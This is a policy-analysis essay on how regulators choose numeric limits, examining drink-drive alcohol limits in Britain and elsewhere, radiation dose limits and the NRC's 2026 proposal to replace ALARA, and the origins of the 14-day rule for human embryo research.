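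The most encouraging recent case is Utah, which at the end of 2018 became the first American state to lower its limit from 0.08% to 0.05%. The federal evaluation, published in 2022, compared 2019 with 2016, the last full year before the state passed the law. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8%, compared with 5.6% in the rest of the country. More than a fifth of drinkers told interviewers that they had changed their habits, most often by arranging a way home.

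But a fall of nearly 20% is suspiciously large. Most fatal crashes involve no drinking driver, so to cause that fall the law would have had to prevent a very large share of the crashes that do. Fatal crashes went from 259 to 225, and yearly counts of that size often differ by 20 or so by chance. The law may well have helped, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole fall.

Scotland offers a better comparison, because it lowered its limit from 80 to 50 on 5 December 2014 while England and Wales kept 80. Haghpanahan and colleagues (2019, *Lancet*) followed weekly crash rates in both places from 2013 to 2016, allowing for the amount of traffic, and found no fall in Scotland. Compared with England and Wales, its crash rate rose by 7%. A stricter alcohol limit is unlikely to have caused that, so something else probably differed between the two. Serious and fatal crashes did not fall either,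 nor did single-vehicle crashes at night, which are the most likely to involve drink.

Part of the explanation is that the expected effect is too small to detect. Drink-drive collisions account for about 5% of British road casualties, so a law that prevented a tenth of them would lower the total by only 0.5%, which a study of all crashes could not detect. An effect on deaths would be no easier to detect. The Department for Transport estimates that a lower limit in England and Wales would prevent 25 to 100 deaths a year. Scaled to Scotland's population, that would be two to nine deaths, and Scottish road deaths can change by twenty or more from one year to the next. The result for night-time crashes is harder to explain this way.

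Official statistics don't help much, because the legal limit helps determine which collisions count as drink-driving. In 2024, 4.8% of road casualties in both Scotland and England were in drink-drive collisions. But Scotland counts a driver at 60 mg as a drink-driver and England does not, so Scotland's share may be lower than England's if both are measured against the same limit.

Most people who have looked at Scotland blame weak enforcement. The Institute of Alcohol Studies cites two research teams who thought so, and the BMA argues that Scotland changed its limit without enough policing or public education. No one has tested this directly, by policing one part of Scotland harder than another. But it fits the record for Great Britain as a whole, where deaths in drink-drive collisions fell by 88% between 1979 and 2015, nearly all of that time under an unchanged 80 mg limit. Safer cars explain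 some of this, but not why the share of road deaths involving a drink-driver also fell, from 26% in 1979 to 15% in 1989. The BMA reports that police enforcement on British roads has fallen by 63% since 2009, and total road deaths have hardly fallen since 2010.

A driver's chance of being breathalysed is small. *A sobering warning for anyone driving a car this Christmas* (Jervis, 2026) reports that police breathalysed more than 34,000 people in December 2025, twice the usual monthly figure. That suggests around 220,000 tests a year. With well over 30 million drivers, the average driver could expect to wait more than a century for a test.

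Most results from other countries are better than Scotland's, but most also coincided with other changes. The Institute of Alcohol Studies reports that Sweden's move to 20 in 1990 cut fatal crashes by 9.7%, and that crashes also fell among the most serious offenders, whom a change at the bottom of the scale shouldn't have affected. Either the new limit changed attitudes to drinking and driving generally or something else was reducing crashes at the same time. When Japan lowered its limit from 50 to 30 in 2002, deaths involving drink-driving fell by 26.7%, but Japan also sharply increased its penalties that year. In Australia, fatal crashes fell by 18% in Queensland and 8% in New South Wales after both states lowered their limits from 80 to 50.

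On balance, a lower limit probably saves some lives if drivers expect police to enforce it, and very few if they don't.

### The proposal for England and Wales

In Parallel Parliament's *Driving under Influence* (2026), a minister describes the English and Welsh limit as the highest in Europe. The government published its Road Safety Strategy on 7 January 2026. The consultation that followed ran until 11 May, according to Ashtons Legal's *Road traffic*. Although reports had named 50 as the planned limit, the government gave no preferred option in the consultation paper and asked people to suggest a figure.

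The government has not yet made a decision, and for now the limit remains 80. UK Parliament's *Driving under Influence* (2026) records a minister's answer on 5 June that the government was considering the responses. Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders* reports that the government was still preparing its reply on 26 November. The Department for Transport's *Christmas crackdown on drug drivers* (2026), published on 3 December, announced about 20,000 extra roadside drug tests but no new alcohol limit.

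Those who want to keep the limit at 80 mostly argue that effort should go into other measures. Irving (2026), a publican in Carlisle, thinks a cut would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement and sanctions would do more for safety (*Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*). The RAC, a motoring organisation, does not oppose a cut but points out that it would not stop habitual offenders, thousands of whom have three or more convictions. It wants courts to order alcolocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. In California, according to its review, fitting them within two years of an arrest reduced reoffending by 17%.

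The evidence on pubs is mildly against Irving. Haghpanahan and colleagues found that alcohol sales in Scottish pubs and restaurants fell by only 0.7% after the change, and a minister, in an answer in Parallel Parliament, saw no sign of widespread or lasting harm to hospitality. But 0.7% is an average, and a village pub with no bus and no taxis could lose far more of its trade. The government has promised a proper assessment.

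The argument for a 50 mg limit is that risk is already well above the sober level between 50 and 80, and that nearly all of Europe has a limit of 50 or less. The number of lives it would save is uncertain. A review by Sir Peter North estimated 43 to 168 in the first year, whereas Allsop calculated in 2015 that the lower limit would have saved about 25 a year between 2010 and 2013. The Faculty of Public Health's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* would accept 50 for most drivers, with 20 for new and commercial drivers, as a step towards 20 for everybody. Drinkaware (2026), an alcohol education charity, supports lowering the limit as part of a package with enforcement and education.

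Supporters of a 20 mg limit want one that people can remember. Alcohol Change UK's *Consultation response* treats 20 mg as meaning essentially no alcohol beyond what the body may naturally contain. The Institute of Alcohol Studies cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of people either gave the wrong limit or didn't know it, and complains that the government tells people not to drink and drive while the law lets them. This is a good argument under the second of the five tests, because drivers can check whether they have drunk any alcohol but not whether they are below 50 mg.

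The safety argument for 20 over 50 is weaker and depends on which risk estimates one accepts. Blomberg and colleagues found hardly any extra crash risk below 40 mg, while NICE found at least three times the risk of death between 20 and 50. A limit of 20 would also catch more people the morning after drinking. The body clears roughly 15 mg an hour, so someone who stops drinking at midnight with 150 mg in the blood still has about 30 at eight o'clock, which is over a limit of 20 but under one of 50 or 80. Some of these drivers will be impaired, if only by the late night, but they won't think of themselves as drink-drivers, and a campaign against drinking before driving won't reach them.

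For most drivers, a limit of 50 mg per 100 ml of blood seems better than 80, provided that it comes with money for policing. The evidence is too thin to decide between 50 and 20, and the choice depends largely on how much inconvenience the public will accept for a simpler message.

### Allowing for error in the measurement

Courts have to apply an exact legal limit using inexact measurements. A laboratory that tests the same blood twice will get slightly different results, and breath machines vary more. If courts took every reading at face value, they would treat about half of the drivers whose true level was exactly 80 as over the limit.

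Laboratories in England and Wales therefore subtract 6 mg from a blood result of up to 100 mg, and 6% from a higher one, before anyone compares it with the limit. Suppose the laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mg, so that about two-thirds of results fall within 2 mg of the true level. If a driver is exactly at the limit of 80 mg, the adjusted result will exceed it only when the original reading is more than 6 mg too high, which happens about once in 740 tests. The subtraction also means that a driver whose true level is 84 mg will usually get an adjusted result within the limit. Criminal courts generally prefer that mistake to convicting someone who kept within the law.

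The allowance for breath is larger. Officers take two specimens and use the lower. The limit is 35 micrograms, but police don't normally prosecute below 40. At the usual ratio of breath to blood, 40 micrograms corresponds to about 92 mg, so for most drivers the limit in practice is closer to 90 mg than 80. A small problem with this margin is that drivers who know about it can treat 39 micrograms as the limit.

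Delay is another source of error. If a driver gives a specimen an hour after a crash, their blood-alcohol level may have fallen by 15 mg, or it may have risen if the last drink was still being absorbed. British courts assume that the level at the time of driving was at least as high as the level in the specimen. This avoids a dispute between experts in every case, but it risks injustice to a driver who drank just before setting off and would have finished the journey before the alcohol took effect.

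A fixed margin matters more as the limit falls, because 6 mg is 7.5% of an 80 mg limit but 30% of a 20 mg limit. If England adopted a 20 mg limit, the breath equivalent would be 9 micrograms. If police also kept their present allowance of 5 micrograms, they would prosecute only from 14 micrograms, which is about 32 mg in blood. They would have to buy better instruments, accept more wrongful convictions or admit that the real limit was well above 20 mg.

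A zero limit leaves no margin for error. Instruments don't reliably read zero for a sober person, and mouthwash or a trace of naturally produced alcohol can register. South Africa's transport minister is nevertheless pursuing a zero limit and hoped to have cabinet agreement by the end of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Government Pursues Strict Zero Percent Blood Alcohol Policy* (2026). Experts quoted by Mabena (2026), in *A dry festive season in 2027 as zero alcohol limit is proposed*, warn that changing the limit without fixing enforcement could lead to wrongful arrests and more bribery. Officers could demand bribes from drivers by threatening to arrest them over a trace of alcohol.

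## Setting a limit where no dose is known to be safe: radiation

Unlike drivers' alcohol levels, people's radiation exposure can't be reduced to zero. Radiation comes from rocks, space, radon gas that seeps into houses, and the potassium in our own bodies. Regulators therefore can't ban all exposure. They also can't set the limit at the dose where cancer risk begins, because no one has found such a dose. Any limit leaves some risk below it, and its defenders have to explain why that much risk is tolerable.

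### What a sievert measures

Physicists measure the energy that radiation leaves in the body in grays, where one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue. The same energy does more harm from some types of radiation than from others, so regulators multiply the dose by 1 for X-rays and gamma rays but by 20 for alpha particles, whose damage is concentrated over a short distance. They then weight each organ's dose by that organ's share of the overall risk, using 0.12 for the lungs and 0.04 for the thyroid. The result is the effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv). If a worker breathes in dust that gives his lungs 1 milligray of alpha radiation, his effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12, or 2.4 millisieverts (mSv).

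The average person worldwide also receives about that much from natural sources each year. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Americans still use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

Like blood alcohol, effective dose is a proxy. It represents cancer risk in an average person and is calculated with weights that a committee chose. At the same dose in millisieverts, a young girl's risk is higher than a middle-aged man's.

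### Burns and cancers

Very large doses of radiation can burn the skin, cloud the lens of the eye or destroy bone marrow. These injuries, called tissue effects, occur only when radiation kills enough of a tissue's cells, which takes a minimum dose. Regulators can estimate that dose from accidents and radiotherapy patients, and set a limit safely below it. But cancer may start from a single damaged cell. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and specialists call such effects stochastic, meaning random.

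Even for tissue effects, the threshold can be uncertain. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most countries follow, used to think that cataracts needed a dose of several grays. It now puts the threshold at 0.5 gray, and some research suggests there may be none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and most radioactive materials, still allows the lens of the eye 150 mSv a year and points out that this is less than half the new threshold. But the ICRP's threshold is for the total dose over all years of exposure, so a worker at the American limit would reach it in under four years.

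For cancer, most regulators use the linear no-threshold model. It starts from the cancers seen at higher doses, mainly among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and extends a straight line down to zero:

extra risk = dose × risk coefficient

The linear no-threshold model assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so halving the dose halves the risk, and any dose above zero carries some risk. The ICRP judges that small or slowly delivered doses do less harm per unit, so it halves the slope for low doses, but it still treats risk as proportional to dose in that range.

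Sharing a dose among more people therefore doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers. Suppose a repair inside a reactor exposes workers to 200 mSv in total. At the ICRP's current coefficient for workers, 4.1% per sievert, the repair adds about 0.008 expected cancers whether four workers take 50 mSv each or ten take 20. A lower limit for each worker spreads the risk more fairly, but an employer can comply by hiring more workers. Preventing cancers requires reducing the total dose, for example with thicker shielding or a quicker repair.

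### From a harmless dose to a permitted one

The earliest limits assumed that a safe dose existed. In the 1920s Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist in New York, estimated the doses of staff in well-run X-ray rooms and saw no injuries among them. He proposed a monthly "tolerance dose" of one-hundredth of the amount that reddens skin. In 1934 the ICRP's predecessor recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day, or roughly 500 mSv over a working year, which is 25 times the present international limit for workers.

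Over the next two decades, scientists gradually lost confidence that a harmless dose existed. Hermann Muller had reported in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found the number of mutations roughly proportional to dose. After the Second World War, American advisers replaced "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", acknowledging that some risk might remain. Leukaemia then appeared among the atomic bomb survivors, and fallout from weapons tests alarmed the public. By the end of the 1950s, the ICRP had cut its limit for workers to an average of 50 mSv a year.

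In 1977 the ICRP justified its dose limit for workers by comparing radiation work with other occupations. In industries regarded as safe, accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. The ICRP's estimate at the time was that radiation carried a fatal cancer risk of about 1.25% per sievert. Workers under the annual limit of 50 mSv received about 5 mSv on average, which meant a risk of about 0.6 in 10,000, so radiation work compared well with other safe jobs. A worker who received the full 50 mSv would have run a risk of about 6 in 10,000, so the comparison depended on very few workers receiving that much.

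Comparing deaths in this way somewhat overstates the relative harm of radiation, since an accident may kill a worker at 30, while a radiation cancer usually appears decades after the exposure. The benchmark also changes with accident rates. American workplaces had about 3.5 fatal injuries per 100,000 workers in 2023. A regulator who followed the 1977 method faithfully would have to tighten the dose limit whenever building sites got safer, even without new evidence about radiation.

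### The edge of the tolerable

By 1990 researchers had followed the bomb survivors for longer and had revised the estimates of their doses. The ICRP raised its coefficient for fatal cancer among workers to 4% per sievert, more than three times the old figure. To keep the risk at the limit unchanged, it would have had to lower the limit to about 16 mSv. It chose 20 mSv, which cut the permitted dose by more than half, but it accepted slightly more risk at the limit than it had in 1977.

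The International Commission on Radiological Protection's 1990 recommendations also changed the argument for dose limits by sorting exposures into three bands. Nobody should receive an unacceptable exposure in normal work on any reasonable basis. A tolerable exposure is unwelcome, but people can reasonably put up with it. An exposure is acceptable once its managers have done everything reasonable to reduce it. The dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable, so a worker who receives 19 mSv a year is within the 20 mSv limit, but his employer may still need to reduce the dose. Some proposals for AI risk thresholds use a similar scheme.

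To set the limit, the ICRP calculated the risk to someone who received the same dose every year of a working life. The chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would be 1.8% at 10 mSv a year, 3.6% at 20, 5.3% at 30 and 8.6% at 50. At 20 mSv, people would lose about half a year of life on average, counting those who never got cancer. The ICRP judged that a working-life total of about one sievert was as much as anyone should have to tolerate, which gives 20 mSv a year. Employers may average this over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one of them.

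Those figures don't establish that 3.6% is tolerable and 5.3% is too much. In 1988 the British safety regulator offered some outside support by suggesting that workers should face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, which corresponds to 24 mSv at today's coefficient. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is also a judgement, based on the risks that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already put up with.

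The ICRP recommended a public limit of 1 mSv a year, on top of natural and medical exposure. It based this partly on risk and partly on how much natural exposure varies. Excluding radon, natural sources give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some high or rocky places. People don't generally refuse to live there, which shows that they don't find an extra millisievert alarming. However, the neighbours of a new reactor haven't agreed to the extra exposure in the way that a family choosing to live on a mountain has.

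The ICRP's latest general recommendations, from 2007, kept both limits and gave cancer coefficients of 4.1% per sievert for adult workers and 5.5% for the whole population, which includes children. The coefficients give fatal cancers more weight than curable ones, so they only approximate the risk of death. For a worker at the limit, the weighted risk is 0.020 Sv × 4.1% per Sv = 0.00082, or about 8 in 10,000. For a member of the public at the limit, it is 0.001 Sv × 5.5% per Sv = 0.000055, or about 1 in 18,000.

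| Dose each year | Coefficient | Risk added by one year's dose | Risk added by 40 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv (limit for the public) | 5.5% per Sv | 1 in 18,000 | 0.2% |
| 5 mSv | 4.1% per Sv | 2 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 20 mSv (ICRP limit for workers) | 4.1% per Sv | 8 in 10,000 | 3.3% |
| 50 mSv (US limit for workers) | 4.1% per Sv | 21 in 10,000 | 8.2% |

The yearly risk is the chance that one year's dose will cause a cancer at some later time, often decades afterwards.

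### Why the United States can keep 50 mSv

The NRC lets American workers receive up to 50 mSv every year, two and a half times the ICRP's average annual limit, although both bodies use the same linear model. The model estimates how much risk each millisievert adds but doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so two regulators can agree that each millisievert adds 0.0041 percentage points of risk and still set different limits.

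The NRC last rewrote its limits in 1991, largely following the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It set the limit so that a worker's risk of fatal radiation cancer was roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. The ICRP was already moving to 20 mSv, but the NRC declined to follow. McDermott reports that it found the change unjustified because workers were receiving less than that anyway and new regulations are expensive. In 2008 NRC staff recommended bringing the rules closer to the ICRP's latest system, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them develop a case for a lower worker limit. The NRC asked for public comments on a wider revision in 2014, received mostly unfavourable responses, and dropped the project in 2016.

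The argument from actual doses is reasonable in one respect. If hardly anyone gets more than 20 mSv, a limit of 20 would prevent few cancers. But it would also cost little, except at sites where workers do get more than 20, and those are the workers the lower limit is meant to protect. The argument also defends American practice better than it defends the American limit of 50 mSv a year. Under the model, the added risk to someone who received that dose every year for a whole career would be about 8%, and it is hard to find another ordinary job in which a regulator knowingly allows that.

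### The duty below the limit

Actual doses have stayed low at least partly because employers must also keep them "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when nobody is near the limit. This principle began as a recommendation to keep doses "as low as practicable", which the NRC traces to the ICRP's first numbered publication in 1959. American regulators adopted it in the early 1970s. The ICRP now calls it optimisation.

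The duty follows from the linear model. If risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero, then cutting a worker's dose from 15 mSv to 5 prevents twice as much harm as cutting it from 20 to 15, even though the second cut starts at the limit. A limit alone would give an employer no legal reason to make the first cut. Together, the limit and the duty are one of the mixed forms of rule described earlier, a hard ceiling with judgement below it.

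"Reasonably" is meant to bring in cost. NRC guidance gives an example value of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten. At a cancer risk of 5.5% per sievert, this works out at about $9.5 million for each cancer prevented. If a lead shield would save ten workers half a rem each over its lifetime, avoiding those 5 person-rem is worth $26,000, so the employer should buy the shield if it costs $20,000 but need not if it costs $40,000.

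The NRC reports that companies vary widely in what they will spend, but that their own benchmarks are generally well above the official value. An inspector can always ask why a plant did not use an available precaution, so a manager who fears enforcement has a strong reason to buy it. Some precautions also cause harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a low airborne dose. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress that is worse than the radiation.

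### What happens at low doses

Whether all this effort is worthwhile depends on whether small doses cause cancer, which is very hard to find out. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). Suppose 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv. The linear model predicts between five and six extra deaths on top of about 2,000, but chance alone will shift the 2,000 by about 40. To see the effect reasonably clearly, a researcher would need about two million people, even if she knew exactly how many would have died without the radiation. At 100 mSv she would need only about 21,000, because making the dose ten times as large cuts the number of people needed to about a hundredth.

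Diet and smoking make matters worse, since a slight difference in how much two groups smoke can easily outweigh the effect of 10 mSv.

The best evidence comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Richardson and colleagues reported its results for solid cancers in the *BMJ* in 2023. They followed 309,932 workers who had worn radiation badges and compared cancer deaths between those with higher and lower total doses. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. Almost none of the workers received a dose close to one gray. For someone with a career total of 100 milligrays, equal to 100 mSv for gamma rays, the estimated death rate is about 5% higher.

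Among workers with total doses below 100 milligrays, the slope was steeper, at 112% per gray, though less certain. The study had no direct records of smoking, but leaving out lung cancer did not remove the association. These workers also received their doses slowly over years, like the people whom dose limits protect, whereas the bomb survivors received theirs in an instant. If 20% of people die of solid cancer anyway, an increase of 52% per gray adds roughly 10 percentage points per sievert, more than twice the ICRP's coefficient for workers. This crude calculation ignores age and delay, but it gives little reason to think the official figure is extremely cautious.

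Sceptics of the linear model argue that the body may cope with radiation received slowly better than the model implies, because cells repair damaged DNA and damaged cells often destroy themselves. Some go further and argue for hormesis, the theory that low doses are good for people. Sceptics also point to places with high natural radiation. In Kerala, in southern India, Nair and colleagues (2009) followed about 70,000 people living on or near radioactive sands and found no excess of cancer. But their confidence interval ran from a large protective effect to a 46% increase in cancer risk per gray, nearly as high as the INWORKS estimate.

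In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear model. The petitioners wanted the limit for workers doubled to 100 mSv, the limit for the public raised to the same level, and the lower limits for children and pregnant women removed. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, partly because no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

As the sceptics say, no study has shown a risk from a single dose of a few millisieverts, and the linear model could be wrong at such doses, but there could still be an effect too small to detect. The INWORKS results also make it hard to believe in a threshold high enough to matter for workers. Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in a review the NRC cites, concluded that any threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the American limit for workers. A regulator also doesn't need to be sure that the linear model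 is right. If she thought it equally likely that the model was right and that 20 mSv did no harm, the expected risk from that dose would still be 4 in 10,000.

### The American attempt to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits instead. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, quotes the order's claim that the two "produce irrational results", such as making plants guard against radiation below natural levels. But under the linear model an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever the natural level is, so whether guarding against such doses is rational depends on whether avoiding them is worth the money.

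The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors and those of some contractors, removed ALARA from its rules in 2025 without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang. The NRC released its proposal on 1 July 2026.

The NRC's proposal conceded little to the White House on the science. The NRC considered a "go/no-go" system, in which any dose under the limit would need no further precautions, and concluded that the evidence did not support one. It found no scientific consensus on a dose below which cancer risk disappears, and no alternative model ready for use in regulation. It therefore kept a linear model and the annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. In *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) think this makes the rule easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new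 evidence has appeared since.

The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", under which precautions increase as doses rise through fixed steps. As under current rules, workers would need radiation training above 1 mSv a year, and employers would have to monitor each worker's dose above 5 mSv. Below the limit, an employer could decline a further precaution by showing that it costs too much for the dose it prevents. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price.

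#### The case for the change

The NRC (2026) says the change makes its rules clearer without reducing safety. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the limits "remain unchanged" and that the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity". This is the usual argument for a rule over a standard, and it has some merit. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told McDermott that ALARA had created a "moving target". A company designing a new reactor has to decide how thick to make a wall years before an inspector sees it, and it could use a fixed price per person-rem to decide when to stop adding shielding.

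Supporters also doubt that doses would rise much. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive because it requires extra surveys and access controls, so employers have their own reasons to avoid it. Companies could also keep their existing programmes, which would comply with the new rule.

Several radiation specialists accept part of this case. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University, who approves of the core idea of ALARA but agrees that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University, a member of the ICRP, also likes ALARA but prefers the graded wording.

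#### The case against it

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the NRC should improve ALARA instead of abolishing it. He told McDermott that the principle already allows trade-offs, and that its opponents attack a version that requires the lowest possible dose at any price. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the rest. The NRC says a clarification would not last because the old habits would return. That may be so, but the NRC could have written the $5,200 figure into the existing duty, and its proposal doesn't really explain why a binding price would work only under a new name.

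The financial case is weak on the NRC's own figures. The agency estimates savings of $9.53 million a year for industry and just under $1 million for regulators. Bahadori called the savings "quite small" beside operating costs. Even if all of industry's share went to the country's 90 or so power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem or so a year, or one extra millisievert for each of 20,000 workers, would cancel the total savings. The NRC says it could not quantify every benefit, and faster approval of new designs might be worth much more.

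The limits are also less fixed than the press release suggests. Kriha and colleagues describe an extension that would let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year, provided the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. Under the linear model, concentrating doses in fewer years does no extra harm if the total stays the same. But the extension would let a contractor who does nuclear work for only two years receive 200 mSv, where the ordinary limit would allow 100. Martinez objects that the NRC would extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She would also give workers individual monitors starting at 1 mSv a year instead of 5, and worries that employers might offer rewards for accepting higher doses.

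For the public, plants could apply for limits above 1 mSv case by case. A separate constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 0.1 mSv a year to 0.25. The NRC estimates that this would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site, according to Nuclear News. The NRC says real neighbours would receive far less radiation.

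Higley's objection seems the most serious. The NRC has long defended the 50 mSv limit by pointing out that workers receive much less, and ALARA is one of the reasons they do. Without ALARA, workers' protection would depend more on the limit, and Higley told McDermott that the United States may then need to match the international figure. If industry is right that doses will stay low anyway, a limit of 20 mSv averaged over five years would cost most employers very little, so a high cost would be a reason to doubt industry's assurances. A sensible alternative would be to keep ALARA and set a fixed price for each unit of dose avoided, which would deal with most of the complaints about vagueness.

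#### Where the rule stands

The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment. Senator Patty Murray asked for more time, but Nieh (2026) refused, writing that 45 days was sufficient. The executive order had called for final rules by 23 November, according to a notice of an NRC public meeting. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that follows the NRC's published schedule, listed the final radiation rule for 31 December. By 1 September, its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the date as 17 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, NRC licensees still have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

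## Setting a limit where people disagree about right and wrong: the 14-day rule

In the 1980s, the people who wanted to ban embryo research and the people who wanted to allow it largely agreed about how an embryo changes from one day to the next. They disagreed about whether anyone may destroy one, and no scientific discovery could have settled that argument. Radiation limits are different, because regulators would have a strong reason to rewrite their rules if researchers could show that 5 mSv of radiation causes no cancer.

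The question became urgent after July 1978, when a British woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF doctors create embryos outside the body, often more than a couple can use. To improve the technique, they needed to study embryos that they would never place in a womb.

### Fourteen days, by several routes

The Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, was the first to propose the limit, in May 1979. It concluded that research on IVF embryos could be acceptable if nobody kept them alive past the stage when implantation in the womb is normally complete, which it put at 14 days. The United States never wrote the limit into federal law. American scientists have followed it as a guideline, as Chan (2018) explains in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

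British ministers set up an inquiry in 1982 under Mary Warnock, a philosopher. Its sixteen members took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and other submissions from the public, according to Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Some people wanted to ban all embryo research, while others wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive.

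The professional bodies that favoured a limit disagreed about where to set it. The British Medical Association suggested 14 days. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred the end of implantation, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Some witnesses wanted research to stop when implantation began, at five or six days. On a strictly utilitarian view, harming an embryo matters only if it can feel pain, so research could continue until a few days before the first trace of a nervous system.

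Some of these events are hard to date. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) put the end of implantation between the eleventh and thirteenth days, whereas the American board had put it at the fourteenth. The committee also accepted that development is continuous and that there is no single biological stage after which keeping an embryo alive becomes wrong. It still thought it had to choose a precise limit to calm public anxiety.

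Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, suggested using the primitive streak to set the limit. The streak forms on the fourteenth or fifteenth day, when cells heap up at one end of the embryonic disc, the flat plate from which the body develops. Occasionally two streaks form in one disc, and the embryo becomes identical twins. The committee understood this to be the last point at which twinning can happen, so until then it is hard to identify a particular individual whose life has begun. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she began being herself, she would choose this one.

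In most embryos, day 14 ends just before the primitive streak appears. This is also shortly after implantation is complete and about three days before the nervous system starts to form. People who worried about pain and people who worried about individuality could therefore both accept the limit for their own reasons.

Three members of the committee dissented from the 14-day rule. They argued that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They did not claim that an embryo is a person, and they agreed with the majority that science cannot establish when a person begins. In their view, doctors could freeze spare embryos or let them die, but could not experiment on them. A limit of ten days, or even two, would not have met their objection.

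The Warnock Committee thought that the question of when life or personhood begins looks factual, but that every answer mixes facts with moral judgements. It therefore asked how people ought to treat an embryo, and concluded that the law should give embryos some protection, though less than it gives a child. The majority never said that an embryo acquires rights on day 14. Chan points out that if no single individual exists before the streak forms, as the argument from twinning holds, research before then cannot wrong one. But it doesn't follow that an individual with full rights exists as soon as the streak forms.

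Leaving open the question of when moral status begins also had a practical advantage. The committee would have needed a theory of moral status to announce that it begins on day 14, and most people who rejected the theory would then have rejected the limit.

Critics on both sides accused the committee of avoiding the main question and of drawing an arbitrary line between embryos of 13, 14 and 15 days. Supporters of research inferred from this that it should continue for as long as it was technically possible, and opponents inferred that it should never start, much as people draw opposite conclusions from the paradox of the heap.

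A contributor to the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* finds twinning an odd basis for such an important rule, since no individual could develop from an embryo that researchers are going to destroy. The same contributor has met many people who accept the rule because they mistakenly think the primitive streak is the start of the nervous system. Some of the rule's support may therefore rest on a mistake, though not a very serious one, since the nervous system begins to form a few days later.

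### Everyone can count to 14

In 2017 Warnock explained why the committee had recommended a number of days rather than a stage of development. If the law had named a stage, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have claimed it was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate each case. But, as she put it, "everyone can count up to 14". Warnock admitted that the charge of arbitrariness was partly fair. The committee did not choose the number at random, but it could have chosen a slightly different one.

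The committee had recommended a limit based only on a count of days. Parliament added the primitive streak in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, so research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak can shorten the permitted period but not lengthen it, which rules out the defence Warnock was worried about. Other regulators could copy this arrangement wherever the event they care about is hard to observe but usually happens at a predictable time.

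The 14-day count also needs a starting point. The Act originally counted from the day the egg and sperm were mixed, because in 1990 that was the only way anyone expected to make a human embryo. In 2008, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep had shown another way, Parliament amended the Act to count from the day the process of creating the embryo began.

### A limit that nobody could reach

When the 14-day rule became law, embryologists could keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for about a week. Winter's *Using human embryos in research* gives the record before 2016 as nine days, which a team reached in 2003. So for a quarter of a century, the rule forbade nothing that anyone could do.

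The 14-day rule was much easier to agree on because nobody could yet grow embryos beyond that limit. Scientists gained legal permission to study the first two weeks of development, and in return gave up research they had no means of doing. Opponents had to accept the destruction of embryos immediately in exchange for a promise about the future. Decades of perfect compliance did not show whether scientists would keep that promise once it meant giving up research they could do. Warnock conceded that opponents could now say, though not prove, that the rule had lasted only because nobody had the technique to break it.

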